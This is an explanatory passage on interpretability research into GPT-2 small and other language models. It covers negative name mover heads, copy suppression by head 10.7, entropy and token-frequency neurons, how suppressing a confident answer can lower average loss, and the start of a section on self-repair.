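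Only a few heads in the last layers had much effect on the average logit difference of 3.56. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 increased it, and the negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, reduced it.

The three positive heads, which Wang and colleagues called name movers, attend mainly to the right name, with an average weight of 0.59. The more they attend to a name, the more they raise its logit. To check whether they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the vector at a name's position after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by the head's output-value matrix and converted the result to logits. For all three heads, the name's logit was among the five highest in over 95% of samples, compared with under 20% for an average head.

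Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to the right name, but their output lowers its logit. When Wang and colleagues flipped the sign of the output-value matrix and repeated the copying test, the two heads scored 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. The heads therefore copy names very well, but with the sign reversed, and the paper calls them negative name movers.

They also measured the two heads inside a circuit of 26 heads, with all other heads replaced by their averages. The logit difference was 3.13 without head 11.10, 3.27 without head 10.7 and 4.07 without either. So when the other negative head is absent, 10.7 contributes −0.94 and 11.10 contributes −0.80. Wang and colleagues guessed that the heads hedge against confident mistakes. But the model almost never prefers the wrong name on this dataset, so the dataset can show how much hedging lowers the logit difference but little of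 its benefit.

### Copy suppression step by step

McDougall and colleagues studied head 10.7 on OpenWebText, an open reproduction of the web text that GPT-2 learned from. They describe its main role as copy suppression, which has three steps. For the text "All's fair in love and", the steps are:

1. Components in earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the text. Here they predict "love".
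2. At the word "and", head 10.7 attends back to "love".
3. The head writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love".

The second step is possible because the residual stream at "and" already contains the prediction. A component predicts "love" by adding a vector along the output direction of "love". Head 10.7 computes its query from the same stream, and its query-key matrix matches that direction with the key at the position where "love" occurs.

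Suppose, as an invented example, that without the head "love" has a probability of 0.45, "war" 0.30 and all other tokens together 0.25. If the head lowers the logit of "love" by 1 and leaves the other logits unchanged, the probability of "love" falls to 0.23. The probability of "war" rises to 0.42 because the softmax redistributes the probability that "love" loses.

To see whether this happens in ordinary text, McDougall and colleagues replaced the head's output with its average and looked for tokens where the loss went up. They sampled from the 5% of tokens where the head had the greatest effect, which account for half of its total reduction in loss. They counted a case as copy suppression if it met three conditions:

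- A token from the text was among the ten likeliest next tokens according to the residual stream that the head reads.
- That token was one of the two to which the head attended most.
- It was also among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

By this standard, 80% of the sampled cases were copy suppression. In one of them, a sentence about Adobe users who "picked easy-to-guess" passwords, the model was likely to repeat "Adobe", and the head lowered that token's score. The sample contains only cases where the head helped a lot, so we can't tell from it how often copy suppression does harm.

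The same three steps explain the negative scores on the Mary-and-John sentences. The name movers in layer 9 predict "Mary", which already appears in the sentence, so head 10.7 attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit. Head 11.10, one layer later, can also respond to the name mover in layer 10. McDougall and colleagues tested this by replacing only the input that the negative heads receive from the name movers, using outputs from sentences with unrelated names. The negative heads then attended about equally to both names, with attention on "Mary" exceeding attention on "John" by only 0.08 in head 10.7 and 0.0006 in head 11.10.

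This makes the task a poor guide to the heads' value. In the love-and-war example, suppressing the copied word helps because that word is wrong. In the Mary-and-John sentences, the copied name is nearly always right, so the heads almost always score negatively for suppressing it.

### Evidence in the weights

If head 10.7 suppresses copies in general, its weights should show this for most of the vocabulary. McDougall and colleagues checked what the head writes and where it attends separately. Let $u_i$ be the output direction of token $i$, as before, and let $e_j$ be the vector that represents token $j$ after the first MLP layer. They used $e_j$ rather than the token's embedding because earlier work had found that later parts of GPT-2 small often rely more on it. If the head attends only to token $j$, and that position holds information about nothing else, the head changes the logit of token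 $i$ by

$$O_{ij} = u_i^\top W_{OV}\, e_j$$

up to the final rescaling. A head that suppresses copies should have very negative values of $O_{jj}$, because attending to a token should lower that token's own logit more than almost any other. For 84.70% of tokens, $O_{jj}$ was among the ten most negative values in its column. The vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so a random matrix would achieve this for about 0.02% of them.

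For attention, they supposed that the query contains only a prediction of token $i$ and the key contains only token $j$. The attention score is then proportional to

$$S_{ij} = u_i^\top W_{QK}\, e_j$$

For 95.72% of tokens, the highest score in the row was the token's match with itself, so when the residual stream predicts one of these tokens, the head scores it above every other token in the vocabulary.

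A head that only attends to earlier copies of the current word might also pass this test, because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them at the output. To rule out this explanation, McDougall and colleagues replaced $u_i$ with $e_i$, which represents the token as an input instead of a prediction. Tokens then matched themselves much less reliably, so the head responds to the predicted token and not just to the current one.

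The head also usually suppresses the tokens it attends to on real text. When its attention weight between two positions exceeded 10%, the attended token was among the ten it suppressed most in 78.24% of cases. A large fraction of the tokens that the head's weights don't suppress are function words such as "of", "the" and "in", but others include "utterly" and "enhance".

The head often suppresses a closely related token even more strongly than the attended token itself. In 42% of the pairs, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed but not first. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed token was a related form, such as a plural or a capitalized version of the same word. For example, in a passage about private prisons, the head attended to "prisons" and suppressed "prison". McDougall and colleagues suggest that "semantic copy suppression" may better describe what the head does.

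### How much of the head this explains

A head that suppresses copying could also do much else. McDougall and colleagues tested this by ablating everything in the head's direct effect except copy suppression.

A head's output is a sum of vectors, one from each position it attends to, so the researchers could delete some and keep others. At each point in the text, they kept the vectors from the 5% of earlier tokens with the highest predicted probability of coming next, and replaced the others with averages. From each remaining vector, they kept only the part that lowers the logit of the token it came from. After "All's fair in love and", this keeps the part of the vector from "love" that lowers the logit of "love", and removes most of what else the head might write.

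They then compared the model's output with its normal output, using the KL divergence. Let $\bar D_{\text{kept}}$ be the average divergence when only copy suppression remains, and $\bar D_{\text{removed}}$ the average when the head's whole direct effect is replaced with its mean. The share of the effect that copy suppression explains is

$$1 - \frac{\bar D_{\text{kept}}}{\bar D_{\text{removed}}}$$

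On OpenWebText, applying both restrictions preserved 76.9% of the head's effect. Restricting only what the head writes preserved 81.1%, and restricting only the positions it reads from preserved 95.2%, so most of the loss comes from the restriction on what it writes. Some of that loss may occur because the head also suppresses related words, while the ablation keeps only its suppression of the attended token itself. For the 1% of tokens where removing the head changed the output most, copy suppression explained 88.1% of the effect.

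The 76.9% figure for head 10.7 is convincing mainly because it agrees with the evidence from the weights. When McDougall and colleagues applied the same kind of ablation to all the heads in layers 9 to 11, head 10.7 scored highest, but many others scored above 50%, so a score above 50% is not by itself strong evidence of copy suppression.

The share of the head's effect that copy suppression explains also depends on the measure. Copy suppression preserved 82% of the head's net reduction in loss. But when McDougall and colleagues took the absolute change in loss on each token before averaging, so that increases and decreases couldn't cancel, it preserved only 45%. They think much of the shortfall comes from the many tokens where the head has little effect.

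The second step, in which a prediction attracts the head's attention, is less certain than the third. The 76.9% ablation uses the head's real attention weights and only limits which positions count, so it doesn't test what produced those weights. In a stricter test, McDougall and colleagues recomputed the attention using only the predictions in the residual stream, and placed no restriction on what the head writes. This preserved 25% of the effect, which rose to 61% when they allowed for related words and fitted a scale and an offset for each token. In the worst remaining failures, the head usually attended most to a capitalised word. They take this as a sign that the test missed some copies rather than that the head was doing an unrelated job.

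The weight analysis treats the query as a pure prediction of one token, but real queries contain more. On the Mary-and-John sentences, the part of the query that doesn't point along the output direction of "Mary" mattered slightly more for attention than the part that does. The name movers write both parts. McDougall and colleagues don't know what the part outside that direction represents, and they don't claim to predict exactly when the head will suppress a copy, or how strongly.

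### What removing head 10.7 costs

Removing head 10.7 raises GPT-2 small's average loss on OpenWebText. Most of the increase comes through the direct path from the head to the logits. The head therefore improves the model's predictions on text similar to its training data, even though it lowers the right answer's score on the Mary-and-John sentences.

The size of the benefit is less clear. McDougall and colleagues plot losses on an axis from about 3.03 to 3.044 nats per token, which suggests that removing head 10.7 raises the loss by around a hundredth of a nat. However, a footnote lists 10.7 among the heads whose direct effect on the loss exceeds 0.05. Either way, the benefit is small compared with the model's total loss, as one would expect for one of 144 heads.

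The average also doesn't show that head 10.7 made the prediction worse on almost as many tokens as it improved. Most heads in the last three layers had a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of tokens, so frequent harm isn't unique to negative heads. Heads 8.10 and 9.5 were harmful on most tokens but still beneficial on average. A head can therefore oppose the correct token most of the time and still reduce the loss, if its helpful effects are large enough to outweigh the more frequent harm.

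These results are strong evidence that head 10.7 is not a fault, as measured by average loss on web text. They don't establish why the head helps. McDougall and colleagues also found that it makes the model less overconfident, which could be the reason it formed or a by-product of suppressing bad copies.

### Repeated sequences and anti-induction

Negative heads also appear on a task that doesn't involve names. An induction head continues repeated patterns. If "A B" occurred earlier and the text reaches "A" again, the head raises the score of "B". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) describes "anti-copying prefix search" heads, which recognise the same kind of repetition but lower the score of "B". McDougall and colleagues shortened the name to anti-induction heads.

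Copy suppression could produce this behaviour without any search for a repeated pattern. Once an induction head has predicted "B", the residual stream contains a prediction of a token that already appears in the text, which is what head 10.7 responds to. When researchers test heads on repeated random sequences, "B" is always the right continuation, so a copy-suppressing head gets a negative score on that test too.

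The evidence fits this explanation. Wang and colleagues had already noticed that on repeated random sequences, their name movers tend to raise the score of the next token and their negative name movers tend to lower it. McDougall and colleagues scored the heads of several models on both repeated sequences and the names task. Among heads that worked against the correct answer on both tasks, those with a stronger effect on one tended to have a stronger effect on the other. In GPT-2 small, head 10.7 had the strongest such effect on both.

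This makes it unlikely that the negative heads exist specifically to handle names. It is weaker evidence about the anti-induction heads in larger models, because a correlation between two scores can't show whether those heads respond to another component's prediction, as head 10.7 does, or detect the repeated pattern themselves.

### Head 11.10 and other models

McDougall and colleagues say that head 11.10 also suppresses copies, but they studied it much less closely than head 10.7, and the 76.9% figure doesn't apply to it. The two heads partly substitute for each other. If 10.7 has already lowered the score of "love", the residual stream predicts "love" less strongly, so 11.10 suppresses it less. If a researcher ablates 10.7, the prediction stays strong and 11.10 often suppresses it instead. Because the heads respond to earlier predictions, they also contribute to self-repair, and they accounted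 for 39% of it in one experiment with the name movers.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) suggests that head 8.6, which helps the name movers avoid the repeated name, also influences the negative name movers. The paper splits GPT-2 small's 72 main weight matrices into 442,368 simple parts, each of which reads one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output. It then traces connections from the output of head 8.6 to the queries of both the name movers and the negative name movers. If this is right, both groups get information about which name to attend to from head 8.6.

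That connection is plausible, but its importance is uncertain. Cao and colleagues rank connections by how strongly two parts act on the same text and how closely the direction one writes matches the direction the other reads. This ranking identifies a possible route but doesn't measure how much it affects the answer. In their clearest causal test on head 8.6, they deleted a pair of parts from the weights, but that test concerned the head's own attention. The earlier replacement test suggests that any direct influence of 8.6 on the negative heads is modest. If 8.6 strongly influenced the negative heads without help from the name movers, those heads should have kept a clear preference for "Mary" when the name movers' input changed, but 10.7 kept only a slight one and 11.10 almost none.

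Evidence from other models is more limited. McDougall and colleagues repeated the attention test on every head in GPT-2 Medium, and the two heads that stood out most were among that model's three most negative heads on the names task. They also found weaker copy suppression in the Pythia models.

Copy suppression requires neither dropout nor a shared matrix for embedding and scoring tokens, since it also occurs in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout and use separate matrices. But the strongest negative heads in the paper were in GPT-2 small and a set of similar models from Stanford, all of which share the matrix, so sharing it may strengthen the effect. The paper didn't work out the mechanism in the larger models, so its detailed account covers only one head in GPT-2 small.

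### Which heads suppress which name

GPT-2 small has other heads that act against a name, and it is easy to confuse them with the negative name movers. Wang and colleagues call them S-Inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, the person whose name occurs twice. For the sentence about Mary and John, the groups compare as follows:

| Group | Heads | Attends mainly to | What the heads do | Contribution to the right answer |
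|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "Mary" | Raise the logit of "Mary" | Positive |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | "Mary" | Lower the logit of "Mary" | Negative |
| S-Inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | The second "John" | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" | Positive |

The S-Inhibition heads work mainly through the name movers' queries. They pass on which name occurred twice and where it first occurred, and the name movers then attend less to that name. When Wang and colleagues reversed both signals, the average logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the logit for "John" was now higher on average, by nearly as much as the logit for "Mary" had been. Removing all four S-Inhibition heads from the 26-head circuit cut the logit difference to 0.24, whereas removing both negative name movers raised it to 4.07.

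Head 8.10 counts as negative or positive depending on the test. McDougall and colleagues class it as negative because it makes GPT-2 small's predictions on web text less concentrated, but it supports the right answer on the names task. "Negative" therefore describes a head's effect on a particular kind of text.

Wang and colleagues identified head 9.9 as a name mover, and removing it from their circuit lowered the logit difference from 2.62 to 2.26. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026), a review of the field, wrongly describes the head as a suppressor that writes against the right name. It also wrongly credits Wang and colleagues with finding that removing the head improved accuracy by 12 percentage points on certain inputs.

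Wang and colleagues also don't report a gain of 12 points. On their standard sentences, the model already preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, so no ablation could have added more than 0.7 points. They also built harder sentences in which both names occur twice, and the model preferred the wrong name in 23% of these, but they don't report the effect of removing head 9.9 on them.

A newer experiment also supports the original label. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) swapped query-key and output-value weights separately between pairs of heads in the circuit, and measured how much the model's predictions changed on 40 examples of the task. Swaps between head 10.0 and the other name movers changed the predictions less than swaps between 10.0 and heads from other groups. If head 9.9 wrote against the right name, swapping its output-value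 weights with those of 10.0 should have changed the predictions a lot.

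## Can pushing against the right answer improve a model's predictions?

A component can lower the right answer's score on most prompts and still reduce the model's average loss. This is possible because the loss penalises confident mistakes heavily but falls very little when the model becomes more confident in an answer that is already right. Head 10.7 and a group of neurons in the last layer both lower the model's confidence, and there is good evidence that this sometimes prevents large losses. It is less clear that these components formed for that purpose.

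### The cost of a confident mistake

Suppose a model has to choose between two tokens, and its earlier components favour one of them by $m$ logits. The loss is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$ if the favoured token is right and $m$ nats more if it is wrong. If the favoured token is right a fraction $q$ of the time, the average loss is

$$L(m) = \ln(1+e^{-m}) + (1-q)\,m$$

When a model's favoured token leads by 6 logits, the model gives it a probability of 99.8%. That is far too high if the token is right only 90% of the time. The average loss is then 0.60 nats, almost all of it from the 10% of cases where the token is wrong.

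Adding a head that always subtracts 3.8 from the favoured token's logit reduces the lead to 2.2 and the average loss to 0.33. Accuracy stays at 90%, because the same token is still ahead.

This head is net-negative by a wide margin. It contributes −3.8 to the logit difference when the favoured token is right and +3.8 when it is wrong, so its mean contribution to the correct answer is 0.9 × (−3.8) + 0.1 × 3.8 = −3.04. The table shows how the loss depends on the lead that remains:

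| Lead | Probability of the favoured token | Loss when it is right | Loss when it is wrong | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 99.8% | 0.002 | 6.002 | 0.602 |
| 4.0 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 4.018 | 0.418 |
| 2.2 | 90.0% | 0.105 | 2.305 | 0.325 |
| 1.0 | 73.1% | 0.313 | 1.313 | 0.413 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

To find the best lead, set the slope of $L$ to zero:

$$L'(m) = (1-q) - \frac{1}{1+e^{m}} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m^{*} = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

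With $q = 0.9$ this gives $\ln 9$, or about 2.20, which corresponds to a probability of exactly 90%. The loss is therefore lowest when the model is perfectly calibrated.

The benefit depends on how often the favoured token is wrong. Cutting the lead from 6 to 2.2 raises the loss by 0.10 nats when that token is right and lowers it by 3.70 when it is wrong. The head therefore breaks even when the favoured token is wrong 2.7% of the time, and does harm when it is wrong less often.

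Mistakes are rarer than that in the Mary-and-John sentences, where GPT-2 small ranks the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. If we count only the two names and give every sentence the same lead, the best lead is $\ln(0.993/0.007)$, or about 4.95. The model's actual average was 3.56, so its lead was already too small. This estimate is rough because real leads vary between sentences.

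### How head 10.7 affects confidence

McDougall and colleagues measured each head's effect on confidence in two ways. One was entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens and low when it concentrates on a few. They compared the entropy of the final output with and without each head's output subtracted. Most heads lower the entropy, as expected of components that help narrow down the next token. Head 10.7 raises it most noticeably, and heads 11.10 and 8.10 also stand out.

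The other measure was an overconfidence metric based on a calibration curve. To draw the curve, group the model's predictions by the probability $p$ it gave them, and find the fraction $c(p)$ in each group that came true. A perfectly calibrated model has $c(p) = p$. Let $d(p) = c(p) - p$ be the model's gap from perfect calibration, and $d_1(p)$ the gap for a model that is always completely certain. The metric is a normalised product of the two gaps, and this formula matches their description of it:

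$$\text{overconfidence} = \frac{\int d(p)\,d_1(p)\,dp}{\int d_1(p)^2\,dp}$$

The overconfidence measure equals 1 for a completely overconfident model, 0 for a perfectly calibrated one, and is negative for a model that is underconfident on balance. Most heads in GPT-2 small increase it, but head 10.7 and the other two negative heads reduce it.

McDougall and colleagues also write that removing the direct effect of head 10.7 pushes the model from net overconfident to net underconfident. But their chart and the rest of their discussion support the view that the head reduces overconfidence, so removing it should make the model more overconfident. The sentence probably swaps the two states, meaning that the complete model is net underconfident and becomes net overconfident without the head.

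A change in the metric's sign doesn't show that calibration improved. A shift from +0.02 to −0.03 would leave a model less overconfident but further from perfect calibration. The metric can also be zero for a model that is overconfident at some probabilities and underconfident at others, since the gaps can cancel. The rise in average loss after removing head 10.7 is better evidence that the head helps.

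It is also hard to infer head 10.7's purpose from the effect of removing it. The other heads learned alongside it, so they could become more confident than they would have been without it. Removing it after training leaves the others at a level of confidence that training had adjusted to its presence. The resulting overconfidence shows that the model now relies on the head, but a model trained without it might be just as well calibrated.

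### Three theories of why negative heads form

The hedging calculation shows that a lead of 2.2 can be better than a lead of 6, but it doesn't explain why a model would use a separate head to reduce the lead. Training could make the earlier components write less strongly instead. A separate head is more useful if it has information that the earlier components lack, such as what the rest of the model now predicts. McDougall and colleagues offer three theories, which they call speculative.

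The first theory is that negative heads form to reduce overconfidence. Once the right answer's probability is close to 1, raising its logit further hardly lowers the loss, but the same increase raises the loss considerably whenever the answer is wrong. The entropy and calibration results support this theory, although McDougall and colleagues note that they also fit the other two. They propose checking versions of the model saved during training, around the time a negative head appears. If the theory is right, the head should help most on text where the model was giving a wrong token a very high probability.

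Another possibility is that the heads form to correct naive copying. Most words become more likely once they have appeared in a text. Early heads might learn this as a crude rule and copy too readily, and a later head could suppress the bad copies. The example "All's fair in love and" fits this account. The theory predicts that negative heads emerge at about the same time as other heads begin copying, which could also be tested on saved versions of the model.

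The third theory is that negative heads cancel a model's tendency to predict the token it has just read. Models like GPT-2 small would tend to do this if nothing intervened, because they use one matrix both to embed tokens and to score them at the output, so the current token's embedding points roughly along that token's own output direction. This might explain why the strongest negative heads were in models with a shared matrix, but not why the Pythia models also have negative heads. If the theory is right, the heads should mostly attend to the current token early in training.

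Head 10.7 largely doesn't suppress function words such as "of" and "the", but this doesn't help us choose between the theories. The output vectors of function words are shorter than average in GPT-2 small, which might make predictions of those words less confident and also weaken the tendency to repeat them immediately. Seeing "the" once also doesn't make it more likely to appear later, so there would be no naive copying to correct.

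McDougall and colleagues warn that the effect on calibration may be incidental. If earlier components copy too confidently, suppressing the copies will improve calibration even if the head formed only to deal with copying. They also distinguish why a head forms from how it mainly reduces the loss in the finished model. Head 10.7's suppression of related words, for example, might have developed after the head formed.

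The head's limits favour the copying theory over a general theory of confidence. If the model is overconfident about a word that has not yet appeared in the text, the head has no copy of that word to attend to. It can still reduce overconfidence on average, because many of the model's confident predictions are words that have already appeared.

Using prompts that contradict what a model has learned, Campregher et al. conclude in *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* that heads favouring the learned fact suppress copies in general rather than singling out false statements. Strengthening those heads can also suppress correct facts. Whether such a head improves predictions therefore depends on how often the copied word is wrong in the given text. Campregher et al. also found that these heads behave differently depending on the subject matter, and that larger models have more specialised patterns.

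### Entropy neurons

A head that subtracts a fixed amount from the leading token's logit can change the model's answer. If the lead is only 1, subtracting 3.8 puts the other token ahead by 2.8. Dividing all the logits by the same positive number keeps the same token ahead. For example, dividing by 2.73 turns a lead of 6 into 2.2 and a lead of 1 into 0.37.

Confidence neurons, which sit in the last MLP layer, do something close to this division. Katz and Belinkov described them in 2023. Gurnee and colleagues found them again in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) and called them entropy neurons, because raising their activation changed the entropy of the output more than raising the activation of other neurons did. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues worked out the mechanism in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024).

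The unembedding matrix $W_U$ responds much more strongly to some directions in the residual stream than to others. Stolfo and colleagues measured this with a singular value decomposition, which splits the matrix into separate directions and gives the strength of its response to each. GPT-2 small has 768 directions, and the strength drops sharply to nearly zero at around the 755th, so writing along the last dozen or so changes the logits very little. They call these last directions an effective null space, and the entropy neurons write almost exclusively there.

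Although the neuron's vector barely affects the logits directly, it makes the residual stream larger, which increases the scale $\sigma$ in the final normalisation. Let $z$ be the stream without the neuron, $v$ the vector that the neuron adds, and $\pi_i$ the logit of token $i$ without the neuron. Since $v$ contributes almost nothing to any logit, the new logit is approximately

$$\pi_i' \approx \frac{\sigma(z)}{\sigma(z+v)}\,\pi_i$$

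All the logits shrink by the same factor if we ignore the learned constant that some models add after the division. The differences between them shrink too, so the probabilities become more even.

Suppose $v$ is at right angles to $z$ and three-quarters as long. The scale rises by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + 0.75^2} = 1.25$, which cuts the favoured token's lead from 6 to 4.8. If that token is right 90% of the time, as before, the average loss falls from 0.60 to 0.49. Direct logit attribution (DLA), which holds the scale fixed, gives the neuron a score of zero. Ablation, which here means removing the neuron and recomputing the scale, gives a contribution of −1.2 when the favoured token is right and +1.2 when it is wrong, a mean of −0.96. The neuron is therefore net-negative by ablation even though it lowers the average loss.

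Stolfo and colleagues tested this mechanism in GPT-2 small by replacing a neuron's activation with its average on 25,600 tokens of web text. They did this for six entropy neurons and 100 randomly chosen neurons, once with the normalisation scale free to change and once with it frozen. Freezing the scale did not significantly change the effect of the random neurons, but it greatly reduced the effect of the entropy neurons, leaving only a small fraction of it for some. They also found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi, Gemma and LLaMA models with up to 7 billion parameters.

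This experiment identifies the route but doesn't show that the neurons help. Stolfo and colleagues averaged the absolute change in loss, so a neuron that made every prediction worse could score as highly as one that made every prediction better. Their evidence of a benefit comes from individual tokens. Neuron 11.2378 (layer first, then neuron) is one of GPT-2 small's strongest entropy neurons. When Stolfo and colleagues stopped its activation from rising above its average, the loss fell slightly where the model was already right and rose sharply on some confident mistakes, which is the same trade-off as in the hedging calculation. In one passage, the model confidently but wrongly predicts "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron activates and limits the loss.

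Entropy neurons can also act against particular attention heads. Stolfo and colleagues built 100 sequences, each consisting of 100 tokens of web text repeated once. In the second copy, induction heads can predict each token from its first occurrence, so the model becomes very confident and its loss drops. The activations of several entropy neurons also changed there. Holding neuron 11.2378 down to its average activation from the first copy cut the output's entropy by up to 70%.

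To test whether the induction heads were responsible, Stolfo and colleagues made three of them attend only to the first token of the sequence, where many heads attend when inactive. Doing this to head 5.1 alone greatly reduced the activation of neuron 11.2378, and adding heads 5.5 and 6.9 brought it close to its level on the first pass. The neuron is therefore a counterweight to copying, since its activation rises when certain heads copy. But the repeated token is always right in these sequences, so the neuron only makes the predictions worse there, as an anti-induction head does. Its benefit must come from ordinary text, where a phrase that begins like an earlier one may end differently.

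### Token-frequency and suppression neurons

Some neurons adjust confidence by changing the logits directly. When a language model is very uncertain, it can reasonably give each token a probability equal to its overall frequency in text, and the output of Pythia 410M does get closer to those frequencies as its entropy rises. Stolfo and colleagues found "token-frequency neurons" in this model's last layer, which change each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. They also found some in GPT-2 small and Pythia 1B.

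A token-frequency neuron's contribution to the logit difference can be positive or negative, depending on which words the test compares. Suppose a neuron adds −0.5 times each word's log frequency to that word's logit. Its contribution to the logit difference is −1.15 if the right answer is ten times as common as the wrong one, and +1.15 if it is a tenth as common. The neuron adjusts the logits only according to how common the words are, not according to which one is right.

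Neuron 23.417 in Pythia 410M pushes the output towards overall token frequencies by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues explain that the model tends to predict common tokens more often than their frequency justifies, so lowering their scores brings the output closer to the true frequencies. The neuron also makes the model less confident, which raises the loss on predictions that were already correct.

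Suppression neurons are closer to negative heads, because they lower the scores of particular tokens. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis identified some by hand in *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023), and Bills and colleagues found others with an automated method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). These neurons, like late MLP layers that lower the score of the most likely token, show that suppression also occurs outside attention. But suppressing certain tokens doesn't necessarily improve a model's predictions. Testing whether it does requires measuring the loss on ordinary text with and without the neuron.

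### Later tests of entropy neurons

Entropy neurons appear in newer models, but some of the original claims about them don't hold everywhere. Stolfo and colleagues argue that entropy neurons must be useful because they keep large output weights despite weight decay, a penalty on large weights that training adds to the loss. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) selected neurons by how little they affect the logits and how much they write into the effective null space. In Llama-3-8B, the selected neurons had smaller output weights than other neurons, so the argument from weight decay doesn't apply to them.

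Tighidet and colleagues also tested whether these neurons limit copying. They gave models a false statement followed by its first half, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The model could copy "Italy", give the answer it had learned, or say something else. They then set the selected neurons to their average activation and compared the result with 100 random sets of the same number of neurons. For Phi-1.5, where they selected 12 neurons, the shifts towards copying were as follows:

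| Original answer | Changed to the copied answer, entropy neurons | Changed to the copied answer, random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| The learned fact | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Something else | 2.5% | 0.3% |

The neurons seem to hold back copying in this model, but the effect is small and mostly concerns cases where the model originally gave neither answer. Tighidet and colleagues report larger shifts of 6.2% in Llama-3-8B and 3.3% in GPT-2. They conclude that the overall effect on answers is in the top 1% of the random comparisons across models. In their limitations section, however, they report weaker figures for two of the five models, the 91st percentile for Mistral-7B and the 92.5th for Pythia-1.4B, which means that nearly one random set in ten had at least as large an effect.

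Rescaling every logit by the same factor doesn't change which token ranks first. The models always chose the most likely token, so rescaling alone can't explain the changed answers. The neurons may have a small direct effect on particular tokens, which would matter when two answers are almost tied. In models that add a learned constant after the rescaling, shrinking everything else could also change the ranking.

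The sign of these neurons' contribution also differs between tests. The neurons make copying less likely, so their contribution is positive on the false statements, where copying is wrong, and negative on the repeated sequences, where copying is right.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) tests whether entropy neurons explain why models become more or less confident after post-training, the later training that turns them into assistants. In both the base and post-trained versions of each model, it takes the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest output weights and selects the ten that vary the logits least. The two versions share most of these neurons, with similar weights, so the paper concludes that they can't account for the difference in confidence. But this comparison covers only what the neurons write when active. Post-training could still change how strongly they activate,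 and so how much they reduce confidence.

In Baroni and colleagues' GPT-2 models without LayerNorm, entropy neurons can't shrink the logits, so these models give some idea of how much a model needs this mechanism. On OpenWebText, their losses were 0.014 to 0.067 nats higher than those of models given the same amount of fine-tuning with LayerNorm in place. This gap reflects the effect of removing everything LayerNorm does, so the confidence mechanism probably accounts for only part of it. Entropy neurons may well help the original model, but after a little more training the other components can do almost as well without them.

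The exception was the largest model on the Pile, a broader collection of text, where its average loss was 130 nats without LayerNorm, compared with 2.44 for the original. The medians were close, at 1.09 and 1.01, and Baroni and colleagues attribute the difference in averages to extreme overconfidence on a few sequences. The problem disappeared when they excluded sequences with tokens that don't occur in OpenWebText, the text they used for fine-tuning. Perhaps normalisation limits the damage from confident errors on unfamiliar text. But the smaller models didn't fail this way, and the result doesn't show that entropy neurons in particular would have prevented the failure.

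### Is a negative component a regulariser?

Weight decay is a typical regulariser. It changes what training minimises from the loss $\mathcal{L}(w)$ to

$$\mathcal{L}(w) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

where $w$ stands for the model's weights and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty influences which weights the model ends up with, but it does nothing when the model makes a prediction. Removing a negative head or an entropy neuron changes the output immediately, so "moderator" would describe such a component better.

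Katz and Belinkov used the word "regularizers" for neurons later called entropy neurons. According to Stolfo and colleagues, the pair speculated that these neurons add a constant bias to the residual stream. But that can't be the whole explanation. If a neuron always wrote the same vector, replacing its activation with its average would change nothing, but Stolfo and colleagues found that this changed the loss. The activation of neuron 11.2378 also rises on repeated text and falls when the induction heads stop working.

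To test whether a component acted as a regulariser during training, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without it and compare them on unseen text. Removing a head from a trained model can't answer the question, because the other components have already finished learning. Baroni and colleagues' fine-tuning comes closer, but it started from models already trained with LayerNorm.

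Dropout is the only regulariser for which there is some direct evidence. Copy suppression can develop without it, since it occurs in the Pythia models, which were trained without dropout. Entropy neurons can too, since Stolfo and colleagues found them in the same family of models. Dropout might still strengthen copy suppression, but so might using the same matrix to embed and score tokens, which Pythia also doesn't do. Separating these effects would require models that differ only in whether they were trained with dropout.

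## How do negative components respond when earlier components change?

A component that counterbalances another should subtract less when the other stops contributing. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which an early head adds $x$ to the right answer's logit and a later component responds by subtracting $0.7x$. Together they add $0.3x$. Ablating the early head removes both its $x$ and the later component's $-0.7x$ response, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$.

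By contrast, a component that subtracts the same amount on every prompt keeps subtracting it when we ablate the early head, so the logit falls by the full $x$. Ablating earlier components can therefore show whether a negative component reacts to them, but not whether the reaction is useful, because a defective component might also cancel good information whenever it appeared.

Self-repair is the gap between the change we would expect from a component's direct effect and the change that actually occurs. Rushing and Nanda define it as

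$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where DE is the ablated head's direct effect and both changes are ablated minus intact. If a head with a direct effect of 0.5 is gone and the logit has fallen by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Those 0.3 logits could come from later components that oppose the answer less, from later components that support it more, or from the final normalisation.

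### The Hydra study

McGrath and colleagues looked for self-repair in their 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla-type model, using 1,209 factual prompts from the Counterfact dataset. A typical prompt is "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model should complete with "baseball". On each prompt they tracked the centred logit of the model's most likely next token. They scored every attention and MLP layer twice, once by direct logit attribution (DLA) and once by resample ablation, which replaces a layer's output with its outputs from other prompts, in this case 15 of them.

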